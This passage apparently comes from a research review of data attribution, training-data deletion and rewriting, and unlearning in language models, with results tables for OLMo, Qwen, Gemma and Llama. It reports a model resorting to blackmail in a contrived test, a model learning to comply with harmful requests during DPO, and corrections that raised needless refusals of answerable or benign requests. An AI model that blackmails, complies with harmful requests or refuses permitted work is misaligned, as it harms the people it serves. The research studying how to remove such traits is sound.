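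In another test, Rosser and colleagues took answers in which the published fine-tuned model showed a habit, cut them off just before the habit appeared, and had both that model and the mid-trained model continue them. The mid-trained model showed most of the habits too, but not validation of feelings or refusal. This supports the idea that most habits were present before fine-tuning, though the opening of an answer may itself have made the habit more likely.

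OLMo could plausibly have learned these habits before fine-tuning, because its mid-training data included Tulu 3, which the developers later reused in the fine-tuning data. Rosser and colleagues therefore repeated some tests on the model from before mid-training, which needed four times as much fine-tuning to become a coherent assistant. Deletion then worked somewhat better, particularly the 10% deletion aimed at validating feelings, and single-subject training reproduced less of the full model's behaviour. Both results fit the view that the model had already learned the habits in mid-training. But the retrained models that showed less of a habit were often worse assistants too, so general damage may account for some of the improvement.

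Validation of feelings remains the hardest case to explain. The model seems to have learned it during fine-tuning, and few documents contain the phrase, so it looks traceable by attribution. Either the methods missed documents that validate feelings in other words, or many gentle conversations each contribute a little. None of the experiments distinguishes these possibilities.

### Objections and attempts at replication

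Rosser and colleagues also stripped the bold markers from the training documents without using attribution scores and retrained, but the share of answers with bold text did not fall. If this result is right, poor selection does not explain the failure, because a text search can find bold markers.

One reader of the work tried a quick replication with Claude's help and found that, contrary to the original result, removing the markers did help when it covered the right data. The reader understood the original experiment to have changed only the coding documents, but Rosser and colleagues describe a change to the training data as a whole. The reader also found bold text in 69% of the model's answers before fine-tuning, where the original experiment had found 29%, rising to 96% afterwards. The higher starting figure would mean that most of the habit existed before fine-tuning. The reader warned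 that the replication used different questions and might contain errors.

Another reader compared the results with an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which a hidden preference survived the deletion of every training sample that seemed likely to cause it. The reader suggested that fine-tuning strengthens a whole persona, whose cues are scattered through the text in ways people cannot interpret. In reply, one of the original researchers suspected that each document in Phantom Transfer slightly favoured the preference and that an expert might notice this. A better attribution method could find faint but meaningful cues, but deleting a few documents still won't help if nearly all of them contain such cues.

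A third objection was that the finding's title, which says that data filtering works worse than expected, is too broad. The researchers agreed that their results do not apply to filtering pretraining data. The small scale of the fine-tuning also limits the results, because a model that gives a usable answer only half the time may not have learned everything it could from the full dataset.

### Replacing answers instead of deleting them

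Deletion can fail even if the developer has identified the right examples. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* demonstrates this for two traits of Gemini 3 Flash: doubting that the year is 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

The experiment paired 10,000 prompts from OLMo's fine-tuning data with two sets of answers, one from Gemini 3.1 Pro and the other from the models that had supplied OLMo's original training answers. The base version of Gemini 3 Flash showed both traits when the researchers fine-tuned it on the Gemini answers, but not when they used the other set. The answers were therefore largely responsible for the traits, which were not fixed in pretraining.

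The researchers then guessed which prompts mattered and tested each guess by retraining. For doubts about the date, they chose the 734 prompts for which either answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, they chose the 540 for which either answer involved role-play. Gemini answers on only these prompts were enough to produce the trait. Replacing only these answers with the other models' removed it, even though the rest came from Gemini. Deleting the same prompts had almost no effect.

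Replacing the flagged examples shows the model how to act in the relevant situation, whereas deleting them leaves it to generalise from other examples, which may contain milder versions of the unwanted trait or suggest the kind of assistant that would have it. A lack of improvement after deletion therefore does not prove that the attribution was wrong.

The evidence is clearer for the date than for blackmail. None of the other replacements affected doubts about the date more than their size would suggest, but almost all of them changed the rate of blackmail. Adding Gemini's answers to 89 prompts, under 1% of the total, made blackmail more common. Role-play is therefore probably only one of several sources of blackmail.

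Google DeepMind also studied negative emotion, which Gemini expresses when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong. Changing the prompts weakened this trait, but changing the model that supplied the answers made little difference. Rewriting answers may not help with a trait like this.

### Reweighting and rewriting the same examples

Luo and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison using influence scores. They fine-tuned OLMo2-1B, Qwen3.5-2B, Gemma3-4B and OLMo2-7B on 64,000 examples and studied abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They measured influence using 300 separate questions, mostly with unknown answers or false premises. They then changed 1,600 training examples (2.5% of the data) at either end of the influence ranking.

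According to the influence scores, giving the top-ranked examples more weight or deleting the bottom-ranked ones should increase abstention, and the reverse changes should reduce it. The actual effects were unstable, no more reliable than those of random changes, and sometimes in the wrong direction. Varying the weights or the share of data changed, from 1.25% to 5%, did not produce a consistent pattern. In several cases, larger changes moved the model further in the wrong direction.

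Luo and colleagues then kept the same instructions but, to encourage abstention, replaced each answer with one of 80 general statements that the model could not give a reliable answer. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained, with the same replacement applied to random examples for comparison.

| Model | Unchanged data | Random examples rewritten | Top-ranked examples rewritten | Bottom-ranked examples rewritten |
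|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting the selected examples raised abstention by 7 to 21 percentage points, compared with 0 to 5.5 for random examples. The effect generally grew with the number of examples rewritten. Replacing the answers in the selected examples with statements of willingness to comply reduced abstention more than the same change to random examples.

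Rewriting probably has an advantage over reweighting because a new answer to which the model assigns low probability has a much larger gradient than an old one it already predicts well. But the random examples received the same kind of new answers, so the larger gradients cannot explain why the selected examples worked better than the random ones.

The influence scores were therefore useful for choosing which examples to change, even though they did not predict the effect of changing the weights. Many examples at both ends of the ranking concerned unanswerable questions. One at the top was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, answered with a refusal. One at the bottom was an obscure question about music, answered confidently. Rewriting a confident answer changes more of what the model learns than rewriting a refusal, which may be why changing examples at the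 bottom of the ranking usually had the larger effect.

When the aim was to increase abstention in OLMo2-1B, ranking examples by the absolute size of their influence worked about as well as ranking them by signed influence. Both rankings had larger and more lasting effects than TRAK, plain gradient similarity, training loss or a probe for unanswerable questions. The probe often picked examples that already had an abstaining answer, which left little to improve. Luo and colleagues did not compare influence with a language-model judge that looked for unanswerable questions with confident answers. Such a judge might have found equally good examples without gradients.

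The rankings also transferred between models to some extent. OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B shared 41.5% of their top 1,600 examples and 49.5% of their bottom 1,600. Rewriting examples chosen with OLMo2-1B usually still beat random rewriting on the other three models, though the size of the effect varied. A developer may therefore be able to correct a large model using scores computed on a smaller one. The bottom of Gemma3-4B's ranking shared 12% to 15% of its examples with the top of the other models' rankings, which is another reason to distrust the scores' signs.

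### Over-refusal

Abstaining more often is an improvement only if the model still answers the questions it can. In OLMo2-7B, rewriting the bottom-ranked examples lowered the share of abstentions that were appropriate from 77% to 68%. This and the other reported figures imply that the model declined about 24% of answerable questions, up from 11%. Overall accuracy stayed at 70% because the new mistakes cancelled the gains.

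Luo and colleagues describe this drawback as minor, since a combined measure of completeness and precision improved and general abilities such as common-sense reasoning hardly changed. They also found the largest gains on the kinds of unanswerable question used to compute influence. The correction was therefore specific to those kinds, but it did not teach the model to tell them reliably from answerable questions. Whether the correction is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with a needless refusal.

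Applying the method to harmful requests had a much larger downside. The table gives OLMo2-7B's scores in per cent, and higher is better on every test. WildJailbreak and HarmBench test whether the model resists harmful requests, and XSTest checks for needless refusals.

| Change to the 1,600 examples | Examples | WildJailbreak (harmful) | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.2 | 84.1 | 51.6 |
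| Deleted | Top-ranked | 78.4 | 82.5 | 47.2 |
| Deleted | Bottom-ranked | 78.4 | 82.5 | 51.6 |
| Deleted | Random | 76.3 | 80.6 | 60.0 |
| Rewritten as refusals | Top-ranked | 88.0 | 85.9 | 25.2 |
| Rewritten as refusals | Bottom-ranked | 83.1 | 83.8 | 36.8 |
| Rewritten as refusals | Random | 79.5 | 84.4 | 50.4 |

Deleting the top-ranked examples and deleting the bottom-ranked ones gave identical scores on both tests of harmful requests, although the influence scores predicted opposite effects. Deleting random examples lowered both test scores more. Rewriting the top-ranked examples as refusals raised the WildJailbreak score by almost 9 points and the HarmBench score by 2, but the XSTest score fell by half. Luo and colleagues blame the broad mixture of harmful requests used to compute influence. The fixed refusals may also have contributed, because the method attached them to every selected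 instruction, harmful or not.

Another limitation of rewriting is that, unlike deletion, it requires the developer to know what a good answer looks like. This is easier for abstention than for a vague political leaning.

### When attributed deletion worked

Deletion has worked better when the examples that cause the unwanted behavior form a distinct part of the data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets, in each of which half the examples were ordinary and half were bad. The bad halves contained extreme opinions, insecure code, dangerous medical advice or wrong solutions to arithmetic problems. They ranked the examples by their influence on how "evil" or sycophantic the model became, deleted different shares of them and retrained.

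Their method, also called Concept Influence, changes the behaviour that an influence function measures. The usual choice is the loss on particular answers, which can favour training examples that merely share words with those answers. Kowal and colleagues instead use

$$B(\theta)=v^{\top}a(x,\theta)$$

where $a(x,\theta)$ is the model's activation vector on a test input $x$ and $v$ is a direction that represents a trait such as evil. The rest of the influence formula stays the same. If one also leaves out the curvature and several other terms, the score reduces to a simple measure of how strongly a training example activates the direction. This simplified score, the vector filter, was about 20 times faster to compute.

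In Qwen2.5-7B, deleting the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the evil trait in every dataset, and training on only those examples strengthened it. For insecure code, training on the full dataset gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100, and training on a selected subset raised it about tenfold. These opposite effects are good evidence that the rankings identified a cause of the trait, because a smaller training set alone would not both weaken and strengthen it.

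Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets, but no method was best in every case. The vector filter did well when the bad examples resembled the trait, as with extreme opinions, but sometimes failed completely on wrong arithmetic. Similarity scores are expected to have this weakness, because wrong arithmetic does not resemble a trait such as evil. For sycophancy on Qwen, a related similarity score that compares the training answer with the model's own answer did best on opinions and medical advice.

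Kowal and colleagues also tested a real dataset of conversations, about 2% to 3% of which were toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. Some of the improvement may come from using less data, since the model became less safe as the amount of training data grew. The researchers chose Qwen2 over Qwen2.5 because the latter already followed instructions well before fine-tuning, probably as a result of mid-training. They therefore avoided the situation in which OLMo-3's habits proved hard to delete.

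Goodfire (2026) found a fault that arose in the training of OLMo 2 7B without anyone planting it. During direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer one and reject the other, the model began to comply with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. It had refused the same requests before DPO, so there was little doubt that DPO had taught the behaviour.

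Goodfire's method ranked the 378,000 pairs by how closely the difference between their two answers matched the change in the model. In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred answer typically complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Deleting the top 30,000 pairs, 8% of the data, and retraining reduced harmful answers by 63%. Random deletion, a judge and a gradient method all achieved smaller reductions. The retrained model did no worse on tests of mathematics, instruction-following and needless refusal. With the smallest deletion, however, the judge and the gradient method did better than Goodfire's method.

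Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the same pairs reduced harmful answers by 78%, with a small loss in mathematics. As with abstention and doubts about the date, changing what the examples taught worked better than removing them. Leaving out the data from the four worst of the 20 models that generated the answers reduced the behaviour by 84%. That deletion may have removed considerably more than 30,000 pairs, so its result can't be compared fairly with the ranking's. Still, it suggests that a developer with good records of where the data came from may not need such precise attribution. Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, reports that Goodfire later traced part of a similar loss of refusals to pairs of the same kind in a newer dataset.

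The successes extend beyond harmful behaviour. Ai2 describes a test in which researchers had OLMo 3 unlearn the literature documents ranked as most influential on its social reasoning. Its score on SocialIQA, a test of that ability, fell further than when they removed random documents from the same category. This baseline is stricter than a random sample from the whole training set, because a ranking that had only singled out literature would not have beaten it.

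## Experiments that vary attribution accuracy and measure the correction

Deleting training data failed to remove OLMo-3's habits, but that result didn't show how much a more accurate ranking would have helped. Measuring this requires keeping the correction the same and changing only the accuracy of the attribution scores. Few researchers have done this, and most of them studied unlearning, where they could compare the corrected model with one retrained without the forget set.

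### Datamodel matching

Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, used attribution scores to decide where an unlearning method should stop. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set without a natural limit. The right limit is the loss that a model retrained without the forget set would have, which differs from image to image. The loss should hardly change on an image much like others in the retain set, while it may change a lot on an unusual one. In their run of SCRUB on CIFAR-10, the method unlearned different images at different times and pushed many too far while others still needed more training.

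Their method, datamodel matching, first estimates the right limit for each image and then trains towards it:

1. Fit a datamodel, a regression over many retrained models, for each image $x$. Its coefficient $\beta_i(x)$ estimates how much training on example $i$ raises the model's output on $x$.
2. Predict the output of a model retrained without the forget set $S$ by subtracting the scores of the forgotten examples from the original model's output:

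$$h(x)=f(x;\theta)-\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i(x)$$

3. Combine the forget set with a small random sample of the retain set, and fine-tune the original model to minimise the squared difference between its outputs and $h(x)$.

Suppose the original output on a forgotten image is 5. The image's score for itself is 1.0, and two similar images in the forget set have scores of 0.6 and 0.4. The target is then 3, and fine-tuning pulls the output back if it falls below that.

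Georgiev and colleagues tested the third step, fine-tuning, separately by replacing the predictions with the outputs of models they had retrained. The fine-tuned model came close to full retraining and took less than 5% of the compute. A sample of the retain set equal to about 4% of the dataset was enough. Since the fine-tuning works well with correct targets, the quality of the correction depends mostly on the attribution scores.

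To measure that quality, they introduced the KL divergence of margins (KLoM). The margin is a number that measures how strongly a classifier favours the correct class over the others. For each image, they collected the margins of 100 retrained and 100 unlearned models and computed

$$\mathrm{KLoM}(x)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{retrained}}(x)\,\big\|\,p_{\text{unlearned}}(x)\big)$$

where $p$ is the distribution of margins and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The measure allows for random variation between training runs. If both distributions are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$ and their averages differ by $d$, KLoM is $d^2/(2\sigma^2)$. An average that is off by one standard deviation scores 0.5, and one that is off by a tenth of that scores 0.005. KLoM also penalises a method that ruins the model. Some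 older tests only check whether forgotten images look like images the model has never seen, and a model that guesses at random would pass them.

On CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet, datamodel matching approximated retraining better than gradient ascent, SCRUB or fine-tuning on the retain set did. Several of these older methods often scored worse than leaving the model unchanged. Datamodel matching's weakest results were on some images in the retain set, perhaps because fine-tuning undid some of the original model's overfitting.

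### Making the scores worse

Georgiev and colleagues then varied the number of retrained models used to fit the regressions, from 1,000 to 40,000. The LDS kept rising with the number of models, but KLoM levelled off. They suggest the two differ because the LDS tests predictions for random subsets like those used in fitting, while KLoM tests predictions for small forget sets that are often not random.

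Two further reasons seem to follow from the formulas. First, the target $h(x)$ uses only the scores of the forgotten examples, because the original model's output already reflects all the others. The LDS adds up the scores of every example in a large random subset, so it keeps improving as scores that are irrelevant to the forget set become more accurate. Second, KLoM depends on the square of the error, so reducing an error from 1 standard deviation to 0.5 lowers KLoM by 0.375, but halving the error again lowers it by only 0.09.

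Replacing the regressions with TRAK reduced the compute for attribution a thousandfold. The unlearned models were further from the retrained ones than they had been with the regressions, but still closer than the models produced by the older methods.

In another test, the researchers kept only each image's score for itself and ignored the effects of other images. For random forget sets, this made no difference, because two random images are usually barely related. For non-random sets, unlearning got worse, especially for the images that were already hardest to predict. In the example with three similar images, the target would be 4 instead of 3. Multiplying all the self-scores by a constant did not fix this, because the missing effects vary from image to image.

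An error in the overall scale mattered much less. Multiplying all the scores by about 0.9 improved the results slightly, and the best factor was similar for different kinds of forget set. A developer could therefore estimate this factor once, using a forget set for which a retrained model is available.

Errors in the scores affect the target through their sum:

$$\hat h(x)-h(x)=-\sum_{i\in S}\big(\hat\beta_i(x)-\beta_i(x)\big)$$

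Suppose the forget set has 100 examples and each score is typically off by 0.01. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel and the target is off by about 0.1. If they all have the same sign, the target is off by 1. This may be why noisy scores still worked fairly well, but leaving out the effects of similar images did not.

The researchers chose the forget sets themselves, so these experiments test effect-size error but not selection error. If attribution had wrongly included images in a forget set, datamodel matching would have approximated a model retrained without those images, and its KLoM score could still have been excellent.

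### Better curvature in an unlearning step

Influence-based unlearning moves the parameters directly, so its accuracy depends on the estimate of curvature. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, varied that estimate in language models. Their method, K-FADE, raises the loss on the forget set while changing the outputs on the retain set as little as possible. For a small parameter change $\delta$, the average KL divergence between the old and new outputs on the retain set is about

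$$\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}G\,\delta$$

where $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix for the retain set. For a given limit on this divergence, the direction that raises the forget set's loss fastest is $G^{-1}$ times the gradient of that loss. This is the same kind of step as in influence functions.

Many methods keep only the diagonal of $G$, which treats the parameters as if they didn't interact. Suppose there are two parameters, $G$ has 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere, and the forget set's gradient is $(1,0)$. The best direction is $(1,-0.9)$, because moving the second parameter offsets most of the first one's effect on the retained data. Using only the diagonal gives the direction $(1,0)$, which raises the forget set's loss by the same amount but disturbs the retained outputs more than five times as much.

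McKinney and colleagues found a similar pattern on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns facts about fictitious authors and then must forget some of them. With the language model Phi-1.5, a step based on K-FAC or EK-FAC brought the answers about the forgotten authors close to those of a retrained model. Diagonal estimates could eventually do the same, but they considerably weakened the model's other abilities. K-FAC and EK-FAC performed about equally well. EK-FAC had produced a higher LDS in Hong and colleagues' digit classifiers, but the extra accuracy evidently made little difference to the correction here.

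Estimating the Hessian from fewer examples also did little harm. McKinney and colleagues tried a range of step sizes, so a curvature estimate that was wrong by the same factor in every direction would have mattered little, but changing the step size cannot correct an update that points in the wrong direction.

A parameter change computed for one model can remain useful after the model has changed. In a test on hazardous biological knowledge, 200 steps of fine-tuning restored nearly all the knowledge that K-FADE had removed. Adding the stored parameter change again, without recomputing it, removed some of that knowledge.

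In *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling*, Koh, Lyu and colleagues (2024) looked for better ways to choose the examples used to estimate the Hessian. They used influence functions to remove one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes from an image classifier, and gave the result a single score that was higher when accuracy was low on that class and high on the others. Choosing examples according to the model's class probabilities, instead of at random, raised the score from 0.869 to 0.881 (standard deviation 0.012 for both). The score rose more with a second-order version of influence, from 0.839 to 0.897. They did not check the influence estimates against retraining, so it is unclear how much more accurate the estimates had become.

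Other methods avoid part of the usual calculation. *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning* (2025) estimates the retain set's Hessian without access to the retained data and bounds the error. In its experiments, unlearning got worse as the number of forgotten examples grew. *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation* (2025) avoids the Hessian by treating forgetting as a form of incremental learning. Its update raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set.

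### Influence from the last layer

*IMU* (Fan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) unlearns a given forget set by gradient ascent, using influence scores to weight each example. An example gets more weight the more its removal is predicted to raise the loss on the forget set, and no weight if its removal is predicted to lower that loss. To save compute, the method calculates influence only for the classifier's last layer and updates only that layer.

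In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the last-layer scores had a rank correlation of 0.992 with scores computed for the whole network. The table shows what happened when Fan and colleagues changed one part of the method while making the network forget a whole class. Accuracy on that class fell below 1% in every case, so the results differ mainly in accuracy on the other classes.

| Part of the method | First version | Test accuracy | Second version | Test accuracy |
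|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data for the Hessian | Forget set only | 92.9% | All training data | 93.7% |
| Age of the scores | Computed once | 91.9% | Recomputed every epoch | 91.7% |
| Examples unlearned | Whole forget set | 91.2% | Top-ranked 5% | 93.8% |
| Weights | Influence | 92.9% | Training loss | 87.3% |
| Layers updated | Last layer | 92.8% | All layers | 61.6% |

Using old scores or computing the Hessian without the retained data did little harm. The choice of layers to update mattered far more. Updating every layer with influence weights gave worse results than ordinary gradient ascent, which gave 72.4%. Much of the method's advantage over gradient ascent may therefore come from not updating the earlier layers.

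Fan and colleagues also report 92.3% test accuracy with last-layer scores and 89.1% with whole-network scores, which they take as evidence that more accurate influence estimates improve unlearning. But the two sets of scores ranked the examples almost identically, so the ranking can hardly explain the difference. The exact weights might, since scores that give the same ranking can still differ considerably in size.

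Forgetting a whole class is also an easy test for attribution, because pushing the last layer away from a few pictures of cats makes the model less likely to answer "cat" for any picture. Fan and colleagues did not compare the top-ranked 5% with a random 5%, which might have worked just as well. When the forget set was a random tenth of the training images, their method lowered accuracy on those images from 99.5% to 97.8%, only about a third of the drop from retraining, which lowered it to 94.3%.

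### Three sources of error in trajectory methods

In these unlearning experiments, the forget set stayed the same while the scores changed. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, also measured how more accurate scores affect the choice of examples. They studied methods that follow an example's effect through training and divided the errors by their source:

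- Configuration error arises when the formula describes a different training procedure from the one used, such as another optimiser, batch composition or learning-rate schedule.
- Algorithm error comes from approximations, mainly the assumption that removing an example has an effect proportional to a very small change in its weight.
- System error comes from rounding and from processors that do not give exactly the same result each time. Retraining has this error too.

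The most important configuration error was a wrong optimiser. The usual formula, which the paper calls SGD-influence, assumes that each step is a fixed multiple of the gradient. Most modern models are trained with AdamW, which keeps running averages of the gradient $g_t$ and its square:

$$m_t=\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2$$

Each parameter then moves by about $\eta_t\,\hat m_t/\sqrt{\hat v_t}$, where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and the hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero. On the first step, this ratio is 1 or −1 however large the gradient is. Suppose one example supplies 90% of a parameter's gradient and the remaining 10% has the same sign. Removing that example doesn't change the first step, but SGD-influence predicts that the parameter will move 90% less. The removal affects only later steps, through the running averages.

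Deng and colleagues therefore developed AdamW-influence, which removes the example from the gradient at one step and follows the resulting changes in the parameters and both averages through the rest of the run. This takes about three times as much memory and computation per step. To check the predictions, they retrained the model without the example at that step and kept everything else the same. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss. The two MNIST networks were trained to classify digits, GPT-2 was trained on encyclopedia text, and Llama 3.2-1B was trained on instructions.

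| Model | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.001 | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.0001 | 0.294 | 0.242 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.00001 | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.0001 | 0.511 | 0.122 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.00001 | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.734 | 0.372 |
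| GPT-2 | 0.00005 | 0.825 | 0.432 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000002 | 0.342 | 0.197 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.665 | 0.330 |

AdamW-influence was more accurate in every row, and often about twice as accurate for the two language models. The improvement came from matching the optimiser, not from a generally better formula. When Deng and colleagues trained the fully connected network with SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, SGD-influence reached 0.707 and AdamW-influence reached only 0.047.

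Most of the remaining error came from the straight-line approximation. A higher learning rate makes each step's error larger, and a longer run gives the errors more time to build up. At the highest learning rate, doubling GPT-2's training text from 131,000 to 262,000 tokens lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.33. For examples used near the end of training, though, the digit networks' rankings were almost perfect at every learning rate.

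The best figures in the table come from digit networks that barely changed during training, which makes influence easier to predict. These networks trained for only 78 steps. AdamW usually moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate at each step, so at a rate of 0.00001 no parameter can have moved much more than 0.0008. A developer who has to repair a fully trained model can't get that accuracy by choosing a learning rate after training.

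### An error estimate without retraining

Deng and colleagues also found a way to estimate how wrong each example's score is. Let $\delta_t$ be the predicted parameter change at step $t$, $H_t$ the Hessian, and $s_{t,i}$ the denominator $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ that AdamW uses for parameter $i$. The error that a step adds to that parameter is roughly proportional to

$$\eta_t\,\frac{\lVert\delta_t\rVert^2}{s_{t,i}}+\eta_t\left(\frac{(H_t\delta_t)_i}{s_{t,i}}\right)^2$$

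Summing this over the run takes one extra Hessian calculation per step and no retraining. In four tests on the digit networks, each covering 4,992 training examples, the estimate had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true error in the parameters.

Both terms grow with the square of the predicted parameter change. Scores will therefore tend to be least reliable for the examples that seem to change the model most, and a correction is likely to act on many of these examples. A developer could use the estimate to decide which examples to check by retraining, although Deng and colleagues did not test this. The estimate also concerns error in the parameters, which can be large without causing a large error in a particular behaviour.

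### From better scores to better data

Deng and colleagues tested whether more accurate scores lead to better decisions by using the scores to choose training data. In the online version, each step begins with a random batch of candidates. The method predicts how much training on each candidate would reduce the validation loss $K$ steps later and trains only on those with the largest predicted reductions. In the offline version, it completes a training run, scores the examples over that run, and retrains from the beginning on the selected ones.

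The table shows the test perplexity (lower is better) of Llama 3.2-1B on a question-answering task after training on half or four fifths of the candidates.

| Method | All parameters, half kept | All parameters, four fifths kept | LoRA, half kept | LoRA, four fifths kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, offline | 2.152 | 2.175 | 1.955 | 1.910 |
| SGD-influence, online | 2.029 | 2.055 | 1.810 | 1.872 |
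| AdamW-influence, offline | 1.957 | 1.939 | 1.868 | 1.872 |
| AdamW-influence, online | 1.886 | 1.933 | 1.764 | 1.859 |

Matching the optimiser lowered perplexity in all four online comparisons, by 0.7% to 7%. These gains are modest compared with those in correlation, which roughly doubled for Llama on another instruction dataset. When the method kept four fifths of the candidates, the difference between online and offline AdamW-influence was smaller than the variation between runs. The comparison doesn't include random selection, so it shows which scores worked better but not how much any of them helped.

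The best horizon $K$ was only 2 steps for Llama, 5 for the convolutional network and 10 for the fully connected one. A longer horizon captures more of an example's later effects but also accumulates more error. When Deng and colleagues lowered the fully connected network's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 and then to 0.0001, the best of the tested horizons grew from 5 to 10 and then to 25 steps, as expected from this tradeoff.

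Online selection probably did well for another reason besides accumulated error. It computes fresh scores before each step, so they describe the model about to take that step. Offline scores describe a run on all the data, but the developer then trains a new model on only part of it. Even perfect scores for the first run could be wrong for the second, which is a specification mismatch.

### Judging attribution by decisions

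Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, argue that researchers should judge attribution by the training decisions it improves. They want it to identify properties of useful data that developers can look for in new collections, since a ranking of documents applies only to the run that produced it. Researchers should compare the resulting rules with simpler ways of choosing data, such as a classifier, at equal total compute, including the compute spent finding the rules. They write that their position fails if attribution cannot outperform the simpler methods on new data.

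Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment by Coalson and colleagues in which the same kind of score led to very different corrections. Coalson's group used EK-FAC to find the sources of toxic language in a model with 160 million parameters. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33% but raised perplexity by 21%. Toxic passages had contributed to the document scores, but so had common function words and a few odd words in harmless text. The researchers then subtracted the influence on non-toxic text, looked for clusters of high-scoring words, and discouraged the model from learning those words during training. This affected only 2% of the words and reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 in models with up to 1 billion parameters.

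Some unlearning methods can use more compute than retraining when all of their compute is counted. Georgiev and colleagues leave out the one-time compute for fitting datamodels, as is usual in unlearning research. Fitting them took at least 1,000 training runs, so a developer with fewer than about 1,000 forget sets would use less compute by retraining for each one. TRAK reduces this one-time compute to 40 runs or fewer. For K-FADE, fitting the full EK-FAC estimate took about as long as retraining on the fine-tuning data, although K-FAC was faster.

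Matlin and colleagues acknowledge that results are an imperfect test of an explanation. A change in the data can help even if the explanation behind it is wrong, and it can fail because of a poor influence estimate even if the explanation is right. They recommend retraining small models to tell these cases apart. The distinction matters less to a developer who only wants to repair one model than to one who wants to keep the same fault out of the next dataset.

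### Which corrections tolerate inaccurate scores

A correction can tolerate an error in the scores if it doesn't use the part that is wrong, or if the developer can measure the error and compensate for it. An unlearning step with a tuned length uses the direction of the estimate but not its overall size, so it tolerates curvature that is too large or too small everywhere. Datamodel matching uses the size of the scores, but a single factor estimated from one retrained example case can correct a scale error shared by all of them. Rewriting depends even less on the scores. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the scores only had to identify suitable examples, and the new answers determined how the model changed.

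Random errors are also fairly harmless when a correction adds up many scores, because they partly cancel. Leaving out the effects of similar images, using only diagonal curvature and assuming the wrong optimiser all cause systematic errors, which distort many scores in related ways and so don't cancel. The correction got noticeably worse in each case. A developer with limited compute will therefore often gain more by removing a systematic error than by averaging away noise.

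Corrections tolerate inaccurate scores least when they rely on the exact size of each score and act on it without a further check. Examples are one-step unlearning with a fixed step length and reweighting that computes a separate weight from each score. Online data selection is safer because each mistake affects only one small step and the next scores reflect its result. Unlearning that stays close to a given forget set can also work with rough scores, but only if the set is right. None of the unlearning experiments here varied how many of the examples responsible for the behavior were missing from the forget set or how many unrelated examples it contained, so they do not show that unlearning tolerates errors in the scores used to choose the set.
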